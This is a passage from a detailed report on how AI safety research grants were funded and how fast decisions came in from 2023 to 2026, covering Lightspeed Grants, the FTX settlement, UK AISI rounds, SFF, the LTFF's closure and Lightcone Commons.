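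To justify the expense, Lightspeed's grants had to do about 5% more good than whatever the same money would otherwise have paid for. In the appeal, Habryka guessed that the S-Process had roughly doubled the value of the grants made with it, and he was more confident that it had improved their value by at least 20% to 30%. He gave no calculation for these estimates.

Even if Habryka's estimate was right, it has little bearing on Lightspeed, because Tallinn could already give through SFF, which used the same method. Lightspeed could only have improved on SFF through its different evaluators, speed or openness to individuals, and Habryka did not estimate the value of any of those.

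### Why running costs were harder to fund than grants

The biggest obstacle to Habryka's work on funding was a lack of funding, which he found ironic. Donors can more easily see what their money is for when they give $50,000 to a research project than when they pay for a grant round, which gets them software, emails and a small share of the credit for other people's gifts.

Lightcone could have kept 5% of the grant money as a fee, but that would have given it a reason to distribute as much as possible, and might have put off the new donors Habryka wanted. In a 2026 conversation that Chen published as *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Habryka said rich people struggle to find someone they trust to give away their money. They worry that an adviser will take as much as possible, or even just 5%, which on a large fortune comes to many millions.

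Lightcone could also have applied for grants like any other project, but Habryka's work as a grantmaker made this difficult. He did not feel comfortable asking Lightspeed for money. He had spent 10% to 20% of his time for five years working for the LTFF, so Lightcone had never applied to it or to its sister fund for community projects. SFF supported Lightcone, but about half of its evaluators usually had to recuse themselves because they were friends with Lightcone's staff.

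Tallinn was already paying for the grants and might have covered the running costs too. It is unclear whether Habryka asked him. If he had agreed, Lightspeed would have depended even more on him, although it was supposed to find other donors.

### Open Philanthropy's decision

Habryka asked Open Philanthropy for help with development and operations, but not for money to give away. By his account, its staff took six months and then unexpectedly told him that they would fund only LessWrong. He had expected to discuss his plans further, and they had never asked what Lightspeed would cost.

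Open Philanthropy's October 2023 announcement lists two grants to Lightcone, worth $2,960,000 over two years. Of this, $2,590,000 was for LessWrong and "exploratory work on new projects", and $370,000 was an "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work. Habryka's summary was a little too narrow, since some of the money could go to new projects, but it is unclear whether a second Lightspeed round would have qualified. The exit grant would have covered about nine months of Lightspeed at Habryka's estimate, but Lightcone had other work to pay for as well.

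The announcement gives no reason for the exit. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy had either never considered Lightspeed or dismissed it early. He did not think it was crazy to expect Tallinn to pay instead. The case for refusing was also stronger by October, because Lightspeed had just finished a round with little sign of the new donors it was meant to attract.

Habryka thought years of discouragement had done more damage than the refusal. Conversations with Open Philanthropy's staff and people close to them had led him to believe that the staff saw his work on SFF and Lightspeed as a waste of time. Outsiders can't check this, since he picked up most of it in casual conversation.

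Moskovitz, whose fortune Open Philanthropy mainly directed, replied to him publicly. He also wanted more funders, and thought reliance on his foundation, Good Ventures, was making them harder to attract. He was sorry to hear that Open Philanthropy might have discouraged Habryka, and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the time and energy that people had recently lost. When FTX arrived, he felt that the field was gaining funders, but after FTX collapsed he became fixated on the problem again. He expected the field to benefit in the long run from having to look for money elsewhere.

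The reply was sympathetic but didn't include an offer to pay for another round. By late 2024, Good Ventures would no longer accept any recommendations to fund Lightcone, including for LessWrong. Habryka attributed this to concern for Moskovitz's reputation. This change came too late to explain why Lightspeed stopped, but it removed the most obvious source of money for restarting it.

### The FTX claim

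FTX gave Lightcone about $4 million in grants in 2022. When a company goes bankrupt, its estate can sometimes recover payments made shortly beforehand, even from a charity that has already spent the money. According to the dates a forum user took from the estate's complaint, FTX made six transfers between 3 March and 3 October. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

Habryka wrote that Lightcone had spent almost all the grants by then. The estate also claimed a $1 million deposit that FTX had put up on Lightcone's behalf. He said this money had never belonged to Lightcone and was still with the company that held the deposit.

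During 2023 the estate tried to contact Lightcone, and Habryka left some of the messages unanswered while he spent months choosing a bankruptcy lawyer. He recalled that every lawyer he interviewed advised him to wait. He later thought this had been a mistake.

The same forum user asked why Habryka had not returned the money, as two other charities had done with everything they received from FTX in 2022. Habryka answered that there was nothing left to return. Lightcone had run out of money by early 2023 and stayed in the red until around the third quarter, so it was short of money for much of the time it was running Lightspeed. He had asked Open Philanthropy and SFF for money to repay FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and SFF's grant barely covered Lightcone's existing liabilities.

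Lightcone offered the estate about $700,000. The estate refused without a counter-offer and sued in 2024. By late that year, the two sides had settled for $1.7 million, a little over 40% of the original grants. Lightcone had also spent roughly $600,000 on legal fees, about 15% of the grants and more than Habryka thought it would cost to run Lightspeed for a year.

Tallinn and SFF's parent organisation provided the $1.7 million, partly as an advance on future grants. Tallinn would pay only half of what SFF's evaluators recommended for Lightcone until he had held back $1.29 million. The evaluators would have to recommend $2.58 million, more than six times what they had recommended in autumn 2023, before Lightcone received its grants in full again.

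Habryka explained the effect on Lightspeed only briefly, saying that distributing millions of dollars did not go well with being sued. The defence took up most of his energy for a year. There may also have been a legal difficulty, because Lightcone was a project of the Center for Applied Rationality, a charity that acted as its fiscal sponsor, and the estate made no distinction between the two. Donors who gave through the Center would have been sending money to an organisation that might soon owe millions.

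Habryka wrote in another comment that he had stopped working on Lightspeed in substantial part because of Open Philanthropy's decision. That decision explains the lack of a new round in late 2023 better than the lawsuit does, because the estate had not yet sued, although the threat of a claim was already taking up his time. The lawsuit then made it much harder to start again.

### Looking for donors besides Tallinn

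Habryka later wrote that the whole point of Lightspeed was to let funders other than Tallinn distribute money. He was glad it also made Tallinn's giving more varied, but that was not his main reason for working on it.

By this standard, the first round achieved little, since Tallinn is the only donor named in the public record. Even the late money for projects that had been rejected apparently came from him.

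Part of the problem was how Lightspeed presented itself. Habryka told Chen that it had mostly tried to convince applicants they would have a good experience, and that he now wanted to explain the benefits to donors. The main benefit is that donors can move a slider to see which grants another $1 million or $2 million would pay for before they commit any money.

Lightspeed's donors could already wait until the end to decide, but the method is hard to explain. Chen, who guessed that he was among the thousand people in the world who care most about how grantmaking works, told Habryka that he still didn't quite understand SFF's process. A new donor in June 2023 would have had about two months to hear of Lightspeed, learn how it worked and choose evaluators, while Habryka was dealing with 600 applications.

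Donors also need time to build trust. Habryka thinks GiveWell won Moskovitz's confidence partly by publishing its reasoning for years, so that people could check it. Lightspeed published neither a retrospective nor its own list of grants. This was a serious weakness, because donors deciding whether to join a second round could find out very little about what the first had achieved. At an hour per grant, one person could have written short explanations of all 95 awards in less than three weeks.

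Still, a single round is weak evidence about whether Lightspeed could attract donors. GiveWell took years to earn its reputation, and Lightspeed might have found more donors if it had run regular rounds and published its results.

### Hepburn's case for another round

Hepburn had praised Lightspeed's communication despite the missed dates, and wanted Lightspeed or something like it to run again. Hepburn expected the organisers could manage the main problems now that they knew about them.

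Hepburn had seen the harm poor communication could do. While AI Safety Support was waiting to hear from the LTFF, Hepburn spoke to a donor who could have funded the organisation for a year. The donor hesitated mainly because the LTFF had not decided, assuming that the fund had plenty of money but doubts about the project. In fact the LTFF was short of money, and would already have rejected the application if the project had been below its normal funding bar. Hepburn did not learn this until a few days after announcing that AI Safety Support would close. A short message from the LTFF could have reassured the donor, even if the fund was not ready to decide.

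Communicating clearly about delays takes far fewer resources than making decisions faster, but Lightspeed still needed someone to run it. When Hepburn asked what another round would cost, Habryka estimated $500,000 a year. He was interested in starting again but didn't know whether it would be sustainable.

Lightcone's finances made a second round doubtful. It had cut its spending from $8 million a year to $3 million after FTX collapsed. By late 2024 it had about $200,000 in the bank, and another year of Lightspeed would have used a sixth of its budget. Habryka still hoped to build a system that could distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but he did not launch another grant programme of his own until *Lightcone Commons* in 2026.

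## Rounds with a deadline run by others, 2023 to 2026

Lightspeed did not run again, but other funders kept promising AI safety researchers quick decisions on their applications. OpenAI and the British government both called their programmes "fast grants", the name Collison and Cowen had used for their COVID programme.

### OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

At the end of 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team was studying how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI partnered with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, to offer outside researchers $10 million for similar work through its *Superalignment Fast Grants*. At least half of the money came from Schmidt Futures, according to a comment on *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*.

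*Superalignment Fast Grants* (Aschenbrenner, 2023) announced OpenAI's programme on 14 December 2023 and set a deadline of 18 February 2024. Academic labs, nonprofits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of it a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants did not need experience in alignment. OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline, by 17 March, so someone who applied on the first day should have waited at most 94 days.

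Four weeks is still quick for grants of up to $2 million, and OpenAI required little paperwork. In its answers to applicants' questions, it asked for a short main application, a brief email every quarter and public results at the end. It also hoped to pay students their computing money directly rather than through their universities.

OpenAI's pages on the programme list no awards, number of applicants or decision date, so it is unclear whether applicants got their answers on time. At the advertised grant sizes, $10 million could have paid for between five and a hundred projects. In May 2024, about two months after the answers were due, OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, and its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Grants already made may have continued, but the company had also planned office hours with its alignment researchers, many of whom had now left or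 moved to other work. OpenAI had hoped to continue the fellowship if the first year went well, but it seems not to have made a second call for applications.

The programme would have suited many Lightspeed applicants poorly even if it had lasted. Its smallest standard grant was nearly twice Lightspeed's median award, so a researcher who wanted $30,000 for six months would have had to propose a larger project.

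### A British programme drops the word "fast"

The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, announced a grant programme in *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), published on 22 May. It wanted research on places where people use AI, such as hospitals, banks and energy networks, and planned about 20 grants. Applicants had to be based in the UK and have a host organisation that could receive the money.

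According to the notice, applications would open "shortly". They opened 146 days later, on 15 October, when the institute was calling the programme Systemic Safety Grants. The government's launch announcement, *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, put the whole fund at £8.5 million. The first phase was worth £4 million, with up to £200,000 for each project.

The application notice, *AI Safety Institute - Systemic Safety Grants*, set out a two-stage review. Applications closed on 26 November, and reviewers would pick a shortlist by mid-December. Shortlisted applicants then had until 9 January to send a detailed budget, information about their partners and anything the funders needed for due diligence (checks on whether an organisation is fit to receive the money). A panel would decide by mid-January, and projects would start on 5 February. The launch announcement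 gave the end of January as the decision date instead, so applicants could expect to wait between 50 and 66 days from the closing date.

The institute has not published when it told the winners. It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to its *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*. The projects were supposed to have begun nine days earlier. The new name does not seem to have disrupted the grants, since by early June the institute's *Grants* page listed the planned 20 projects as selected and under way. The remaining £4.5 million was meant for later phases, but the page mentioned no second phase.

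Even if every date held, the projects started 259 days after the first notice. For more than half of that time, nobody could apply. A researcher who read the notice in May and needed money by autumn would have been better off if the institute had said at once that the grants would start in February.

### The Alignment Project

The institute launched a much bigger round, the Alignment Project, on 30 July 2025. It began with over £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and foundations, and offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million for alignment research. Universities, nonprofits and companies from any country could apply, but individuals could not apply without an organisation.

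According to the government's notice, *The Alignment Project*, applications would close on 10 September and applicants would learn a week later whether they were shortlisted. Each shortlisted team would then spend four weeks improving its proposal with a "Research Sponsor". Full applications were due on 15 October and final decisions between 5 and 19 November, 98 to 112 days after the launch and 56 to 70 days after the 10 September closing date.

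Staff received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and would have had to assess over 110 a day to keep to the plan. They shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The announcement seems to date from about 19 February 2026, when CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation in the coalition, announced its own contribution. If so, it came 204 days after the launch and three months after the last promised decision date.

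The winners may have heard much earlier, since funders often wait for signed agreements before publishing names. The institute could therefore have met its November date even though it didn't announce the winners until February. The date of the decision letters isn't available, so the delay could be anywhere from zero to three months.

The budget had also grown to £27 million by then, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The average grant was about £450,000, so the original £15 million would have paid for only 33 projects of that size. The announcement does not give the dates of the new contributions. If they arrived late, the institute may have had to wait for its funders, as Lightspeed did, but ordinary paperwork could explain the gap just as well.

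The AI Security Institute said in February that the next round would open that summer. Its page, *The Alignment Project*, now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to run other academic grants. Rejected applicants were left with no date for reapplying, although having one is supposed to be an advantage of fixed rounds.

### What government checks add

The Alignment Project planned one week for the first sift and seven to nine weeks for everything after it. A funder willing to decide from the first-stage applications alone could, in principle, have answered everyone in September.

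Applicants spent four of those extra weeks improving their proposals, with help that a new researcher might find valuable, so the added time was not all bureaucracy. The two stages also spared about 700 unsuccessful applicants from writing a full proposal. The 41 who were shortlisted and then rejected did a month's work without getting funded, but a 59% chance of an average £450,000 probably justified the effort. It is unknown whether the longer review picked better projects, and the institute could only find out by comparing its final choices with the ones it would have made in September.

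Payment rules can matter more than the speed of review. The institute's Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 with grants of up to £200,000, planned to decide within about ten weeks. It paid monthly in arrears, after the recipient had reported on agreed milestones, and considered one advance payment only in exceptional circumstances. This works for a university that can cover a salary until the government reimburses it, but not for a researcher with three weeks of savings.

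That researcher was not really the applicant the institute had in mind. The three Alignment Project grants it chose to describe went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio; a group led by economists at Yale and MIT; and two researchers at Stanford. Most people in such positions have a salary whether or not a grant arrives on time, so a wait of several months may delay their research but is unlikely to push them out of the field.

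### ACX Grants and the trouble with judging quickly

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX), runs occasional rounds of small grants for charitable and scientific projects. He opened the third round in *Apply for an ACX Grant 2025* (2025). The application form took 15 to 30 minutes, and the deadline was 15 August. He planned to put in $200,000 and expected about $800,000 from other donors. He hoped to choose the winners by 1 October and pay them by 1 November, but called this "a goal, not a promise".

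He received 654 applications and funded 42, or 6.4%. The 39 grants he describes in *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) total about $1.65 million, and he kept a few others secret. He published the results before 1 November, after 40 of the winners had confirmed they still wanted the money, so the decisions were at most a month late.

Five of the 39 grants, worth $165,000 in total, were mainly about how AI systems behave or how governments should handle them. The largest was $65,000 for Good Ancestors Australia, which works on AI policy. The smallest was $5,000 to generate about 5,000 novels in which AI turns out well, on the small chance that future models will learn from them. The round is a minor source of money for AI safety, and is more useful for what Alexander has written about how hard it is to choose grants.

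*So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program* describes Scott Alexander's first round, which drew 656 applications. Everyone told him to answer within a month or two, but to finish in 60 days he would have had to decide on about 11 applications a day. One applicant wanted $60,000 to simulate possible antibiotics, and another wanted the same amount to study what shapes gender norms in different cultures. To compare the two properly, he would have needed to know whether the simulations had a 10% chance of finding a drug or a 0.00001% chance, and this was one of the easier cases.

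He asked friends and experienced grantmakers for help. His biology panel included an ex-girlfriend who worked in biotech, two of her friends, a commenter on his blog and a woman he had once met at a party. Their ratings correlated with each other at 0.55, while his own guesses correlated with theirs at only 0.15 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). He took this as a sign that they were noticing something real. They probably were, but people with similar training can also make the same mistakes, and the figures don't measure whether the projects later succeeded.

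Three proposals received the highest possible rating from one evaluator and the lowest possible from another. Some of these disagreements were about science. In others, one evaluator saw a useful new way of working with viruses, and another saw a way to make a weapon. Many fast funders let one enthusiastic person approve a grant, but if Alexander had asked only the enthusiast in those cases, he would not have heard about the danger.

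Panel members could agree on the science and still miss something important. Misha Gurevich, a friend who invested in start-ups, asked why one recommended project needed Alexander's money when it had already been through an incubator known for funding its teams well. The most likely explanation, which nobody on the panel had considered, was that its earlier backers had lost faith in it.

Other applicants asked for any small sum so that they could tell a richer donor that Alexander supported them. This worried him more than losing the money, because his hurried guess could direct far larger grants. In the reverse of donor-chicken, several funders might back a weak project because each assumed that another had checked it.

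In 2025, about 100 people volunteered to be evaluators or consultants for Alexander but never heard from him, because no application clearly matched their expertise. Habryka was one of three people who judged the AI proposals. Gurevich and another evaluator, Nuno Sempere, each received $50,000 for their own projects. Alexander disclosed both conflicts of interest and brought in an outside funder to cover the grants. He was more open about these grants than Lightspeed had been about its grant to the LTFF.

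He also admitted that he had turned down some great ideas because he could not examine them deeply enough to feel comfortable. Few fast funders have said so plainly that they lost good projects for lack of time.

### More dates, from 2025 and 2026

At the start of 2025 the Long-Term Future Fund tried rounds again, partly to give applicants predictable dates. People who applied by 15 February would hear by 31 March, and the fund would pay out most of the money by 30 April. Urgent applicants could use a fast track, but their chance of success would be substantially lower. The fund expected to move most of the promising applications already in its queue into the new round, although some of those applicants had expected an answer as soon as somebody read their proposal.

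The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that willingly accept human correction, had the shortest known wait for results. Its first round closed on 23 August 2026 with over 100 applications for a total of about $2.5 million. *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1*, which lists eight grants totalling $132,000, was online by 3 September, at most eleven days later.

One person ran the whole fund, so no committee had to meet. The manager read every application and then had Anthropic's Claude assess 93 of them separately, using a written description of the manager's method. *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications* reports that this took about 13 hours, or eight minutes per application. The manager and Claude disagreed about whether an applicant was promising in about a fifth of cases, and the manager usually came to agree with Claude.

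This made the manager look again, but it is weak evidence that Claude can judge grants. Claude and the manager gave the same rating 73% of the time. The manager had initially rated about 75% of applicants "not promising", so giving every applicant that rating would have produced slightly more agreement. Claude had also read the manager's method, so its ratings were hardly independent.

AI makes applications quicker to write as well as to read. The manager treated obviously AI-written applications as a warning sign, but regretted that this could hurt talented outsiders who did not know how to write a convincing proposal. For its second round, the fund moved to *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka's platform.

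The platform's own first round was far larger, and Habryka expected it to distribute $15 million to $25 million. He named Moskovitz and the LTFF as funders alongside Tallinn, so he had found the other donors that Lightspeed lacked. Recommendations were due by 22 October 2026. By 14 November the *Lightcone Commons* site listed the grants as decided, though the exact date is unclear.

Two other funders promise final answers within eight weeks. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. It closed on 23 October 2026 but assessed applications as they arrived, so early applicants might hear sooner. If the eight weeks run from the closing date, the last answers are due on 18 December. Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* awards $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year to individuals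 and organisations, and aims to decide within eight weeks of each deadline.

The table counts days from the closing date, so it excludes any time an applicant spent waiting for a round to open or close. A blank means the date is not public or was never promised.

| Round | Closing date | Decision promised | Decision made | Money promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightspeed Grants | 6 July 2023 | 31 days | About 45 to 49 days for successful applicants (estimate) | 56 days (set after closing) |
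| OpenAI Superalignment Fast Grants | 18 February 2024 | 28 days | | |
| UK Systemic Safety Grants | 26 November 2024 | 50 to 66 days | | Projects to start after 71 days |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 15 February 2025 | 44 days | | 74 days for most grants |
| ACX Grants | 15 August 2025 | 47 days (a goal) | Under 78 days | 78 days (a goal) |
| Alignment Project | 10 September 2025 | 56 to 70 days | Awards public after about 162 days | |
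| Lightcone Commons | 22 August 2026 | 61 days | 84 days at most | About 92 days |
| Corrigibility Research Fund | 23 August 2026 | | 11 days at most | |
| Astralis Foundation | 23 October 2026 | 56 days | | |
| Foresight Secure AI Grant | Recurring | 56 days (a goal) | | |

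## Budgets and funds open all year, 2024 to 2026

Funding rounds don't help people who need money between closing dates, so some funders gave trusted people budgets to spend at any time, or opened funds that take applications all year. The largest such arrangement was SFF's speculation grants, which Lightspeed had borrowed for its urgent applicants in 2023.

### An emergency grant that everybody needs

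By February 2025 the programme had grown from about 20 speculators with $4 million to about 40 with $20 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The average budget had therefore risen from about $200,000 to about $500,000. Applicants can't easily approach speculators, because only 18 have let SFF publish their names and only six of those list an email address.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) now also uses speculation grants to screen applications for its main round, guaranteeing a place only to those for which a speculator has approved a grant. Evaluators can add others, but SFF says this is rare, and over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant. Applicants request one automatically when they fill in the form.

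A charity that could easily wait until autumn therefore needs an emergency grant as much as a team that is about to run out of money. Speculators have to fund both from the same budgets. If they spent the whole $20 million getting 200 applications into a round, each project would receive $100,000 on average, and nothing would be left for emergencies. Grants of $10,000 each would use a tenth of the money. It is unclear which is closer to what they do.

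The second purpose also gives speculators a reason to wait. They can approve grants for a round until two weeks after its deadline, and SFF warns that some may hold back to see who else applies. Waiting is sensible when choosing entrants for a round, but it works poorly in an emergency. A team that applied on 5 January 2026 might have waited until 6 May, 121 days later, to learn that it had missed the main round. Even that would not have been a final rejection, because a speculator could still fund the team afterwards.

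SFF still sets no deadline for speculators to decide, and urgent applicants have to complete the full form. "To get money faster, you have to provide more information, not less," according to its instructions.

Most projects that find a backer receive the money within a month of approval. A charity approved on 6 May could expect it by early June, about three months before the round's recommendations. People who apply close to the deadline and have heard nothing two weeks later can assume the round will go ahead without them.

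These quick decisions have cost little by the Survival and Flourishing Fund's own measure. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports that speculation grants in the 2025 round exceeded what the evaluators later recommended by $590,000, or about 3% of the speculators' combined budgets, though it would be a larger share of the grants they actually made. The figure is encouraging, but evaluators who think like the speculators will share their mistakes. Speculators could also keep the excess low by backing only safe, well-known organisations, which are not usually the ones that most need a fast grant.

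### Five months for thirty hours of work

Applications for SFF's 2026 main round closed on 22 April, and SFF planned to announce its recommendations in September, 132 to 161 days later. It promised the money by the end of the year, up to 253 days after the deadline. Anyone who missed the deadline could still get a speculation grant, but had to wait for another round to be considered for anything more.

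Evaluators spend only a small part of that time reading. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and has evaluated applications for SFF four times, described the 2026 round in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*. SFF expected each evaluator to work for 30 hours, and more than 200 applications remained after the speculators' filtering, which allows less than nine minutes for each. SFF had planned for 12 evaluators across the main round's three tracks, so together they would have had less than two hours per application.

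Mowshowitz has always put in more than 30 hours, sometimes several times more, and still felt short of time. He complained that the procedure made evaluators return to every application repeatedly, often in short sessions that achieved little. He thought the process "was clearly breaking down" because there were so many applications.

Even 90 hours is only a little over two weeks of full-time work, spread over about five months, so faster reading alone would not shorten the round much. To shorten it, SFF would have to persuade a dozen busy people to do the work in the same few weeks and its donor to decide soon afterwards, which is roughly what Lightspeed tried in 2023.

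### The Long-Term Future Fund closes

SFF funds individuals only if they have a fiscal sponsor, so an independent researcher was still more likely to apply to the LTFF. The LTFF moved from rounds to rolling applications in 2021 and back to rounds in early 2025. The day before the first new deadline, one of its managers urged people to send in a quick application (*Quick nudge to apply to the LTFF grant round*, 2025).

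By mid-August 2026 the managers had decided to close the fund. Caleb Parikh, who led it, explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that they had other valuable things to do, and that far more funders supported AI safety than in 2017. He also wrote that many of the grants he was most excited about had slowed the fund down. They went to individuals, companies or work close to politics, which created legal or reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund, and took up a disproportionate amount of time. Parikh had begun to avoid applications that the charity would find hard to handle.

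A fund can shorten its average response time by turning down complicated grants. But the people it turns down often have nowhere else to apply, unlike established charities, which can apply almost anywhere.

The fund had about $3.7 million left. The managers set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and gave about $0.9 million to a successor. With applicants' permission, they copied almost all the open applications to Lightcone Commons. Those applicants did not have to write a new application, but the platform's recommendations were not due until late October. Parikh promised that the LTFF would answer its own applicants either way.

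### A successor with no published deadline

The Transformative AI Fund replaced the LTFF and takes applications all year, mainly for technical AI safety and AI governance. Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, runs it full-time. For the foreseeable future, the fund expects most grants to be below $150,000, few above $300,000 and none above about $1 million.

It started with about $1 million, most of which seems to have come from the LTFF. The LTFF was spending that much every month in mid-2023. The money would pay for six grants of $150,000, or about 23 grants of $43,000, roughly the LTFF's lifetime average. Lundin was trying to raise more and thought there were enough good projects to use several times as much.

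The new fund's founders call quick, reliable answers a top priority. They gave no number of days because they did not want to publish one before they could commit to it, and they warned that the first few months would be slower. They asked people to judge them by their quarterly reports and promised the first before the end of 2026. That report does not seem to have appeared by early December.

The new fund at first gave applicants no date for a decision. Its caution is understandable after so many missed dates elsewhere, but it doesn't help applicants much. Hepburn had argued that people can plan around a slow funder if its date is reliable. The fund could have promised an answer within 90 days, for example, and shortened that later.

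Lundin was hiring one other full-time grantmaker, and together they would have 80 hours a week if each worked 40. The LTFF's nine part-time managers had a total of between 27 and 90 hours a week in 2023, so the new fund could have anywhere from slightly less time than the LTFF had to almost three times as much. The more certain gain is that full-time grantmakers can answer emails during the working day and don't have to fit applications around another job. The LTFF's worst delays affected a small number of difficult applications, which are easy to put off when nobody has a whole day for them.

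Parikh agrees that dedicated staff are good at getting through small grants, but doubts that full-time grantmaking is the best way to develop judgment. People who spend most of their week running organisations or doing research have more contact with the work they are judging. The LTFF had deliberately relied on such people, which was part of the reason its replies were slow.

The Transformative AI Fund's lack of a track record also makes it harder to raise money. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, had relied on the LTFF and Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund to recommend grants against catastrophic risks, and both were closing. It approached eight possible replacements in 2026 and found only one ready for evaluation, a fund for nuclear weapons policy, according to its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. It will evaluate the Transformative AI Fund in early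 2027. Until then, it plans to hold back at least some of the donations made from October 2026. Donors who want their money spent sooner can still give directly to the new fund.

### Lightcone Commons and its funders

Lightcone Commons is the closest equivalent to Lightspeed Grants. Habryka runs it, and it allocates money using a version of the S-Process. Individuals can apply, and the form has only four required parts: the work, the use of the money, the people involved and practical details.

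The biggest change is in who pays. At the launch, Habryka gave this tentative list for the first round in *Lightcone Commons*:

| Funder | Expected contribution |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million, if others gave another $10 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz | About $5 million |
| Two anonymous donors | At least $3 million and at least $2 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About $2 million |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which Parikh also runs | About $2 million |
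| Timothy Telleen-Lawton and Andreas Stuhlmüller | About $300,000 together |

Tallinn's share is about 41%, whereas he is the only donor named in the public record for Lightspeed. His condition also discouraged donor-chicken, because a donor who held back in the hope that he would pay might lead him to withdraw. But it made the round fragile, because without Moskovitz, the lowest contributions Habryka expected from the others totaled about $9.3 million, which would not have met the condition. Funders could also still leave at any time.

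By late 2024, Moskovitz's foundation was refusing all recommendations to fund Lightcone, so it is surprising that he was now planning to give through Lightcone's platform. Lightcone's standard fee on $5 million would be $150,000.

Habryka hopes that fee will prevent the problem that ended Lightspeed. Funders pay 5% on top of their grants, with discounts for large sums. Lightcone keeps 3%, and evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct. On a $20 million round, Lightcone would earn $600,000, more than Habryka had expected a whole year of Lightspeed to cost. But the income depends on a steady flow of large donations. One of Mowshowitz's readers wondered how long the platform would last when Lightcone seemed to risk bankruptcy every year.

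The fee also rewards Lightcone for distributing more. The platform charges 5%, and Habryka had said that rich people distrust advisers who take even that much. An evaluator who directs $2 million earns $40,000, twice what Lightspeed paid, and so has a reason to persuade funders to give more. Funders can limit the problem by reading the evaluators' arguments and choosing someone else, if they have time. Habryka recommends that donors who don't already trust one of the evaluators spend about ten hours on this.

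Lightcone waived its fees on the LTFF's contribution because Habryka had been one of the fund's managers. A commenter on *Closing the LTFF* pointed out that personal ties were a bigger conflict of interest than fees, because in such a small field many grantees will be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

### Whether Lightcone Commons is fast

The quarterly rounds are not especially fast, given the complaint about waits of two to five months. Applicants in the first round should get their money within a month of the recommendations, although funders have up to two months to send it.

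For quick funding, Habryka offers "direct grants", which work like Lightspeed's venture grants, except that any funder on the platform can give someone a budget to make them. The funder can review each grant, ask Lightcone's staff to run through a checklist, or let the money go out as soon as possible.

Direct grants were limited in the first round. For later rounds, Habryka's goal is for most successful applicants to get at least part of their money within one or two weeks of applying. That would improve on Lightspeed's 14 days, which covered only a decision. The goal doesn't cover unsuccessful applicants, who may not learn the outcome until the round ends. Habryka also predicted that the platform would become the fastest funder of its size by a wide margin.

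Applicants don't need a speculation grant to enter a round, so these quick grants can remain a tool for urgent cases. Lightcone's staff read each application when it arrives and give it ratings of one to five stars. Evaluators can then ignore applications outside their field, which should relieve the strain that Mowshowitz described. He was not a neutral observer when he praised the platform, because he planned to work this way himself as an evaluator in the first round.

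The change moves the filtering to people whose influence is harder to see. One reader asked whether staff preferences would direct much of the money. An evaluator with hundreds of applications and 30 hours will probably start with those rated five stars. SFF's filter is stricter, but a speculator who lets a project through has committed part of a budget to it.

By mid-November, Lightcone's website, Lightcone Commons, linked to a report on what the first round had funded. Lightspeed never published such a report. Other funders can also use the platform to collect applications. The technology nonprofit Ought sponsors an Epistemics Fund there, and people who apply to it also enter the general round, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*. This saves applicants a second form, but a delay at Lightcone could then hold up several funders at once.

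Paying people abroad remains difficult. Habryka warns that sending grants to Russia or India is almost impossible. An Indian reader suggested hiring researchers in India under contract, because the country's law on foreign donations does not cover payment for services. Habryka promised to look into it.

### Other quick money

Grantmaking.ai, a new platform for funding work against extinction risks from AI, came closest to matching Lightspeed's 14-day promise. Its summer 2026 round gave priority to people who applied before 13 July, and the organisers planned to decide on applications as they came in, finishing by 28 July. If they kept to the plan, someone who applied just before the deadline would have an answer in about 15 days. Individuals could apply without a legal entity, and Manifund, Chen's regranting organisation, would pay them. For its round that autumn, the Astralis Foundation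 promised a first reply within four weeks, but mostly for grants of $100,000 or more.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund does not seem to publish decision times, though its name suggests quick grants. It also gives to larger programmes. The UK AISI lists it among the partners that joined the Alignment Project after its launch, so some of the fund's money went through one of the slower processes of the period.

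### Too little money or too few organisations

In 2023 Habryka thought he had found two or three times as many good projects as Lightspeed could afford to fund. The founders of the Transformative AI Fund, by contrast, think a great deal of money will arrive soon and the field won't have enough organisations to use it well.

Their forecast relies on Nan Ransohoff's estimate that people who made fortunes from AI could add between $37 billion and $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give, across all causes. Ransohoff expects much of the early money to fund efforts to make the arrival of powerful AI go well. 80,000 Hours guesses in *Grantmaking for AI safety* that all philanthropic funding for AI safety up to mid-2026 totaled less than $5 billion, and that the field might soon receive that much every year.

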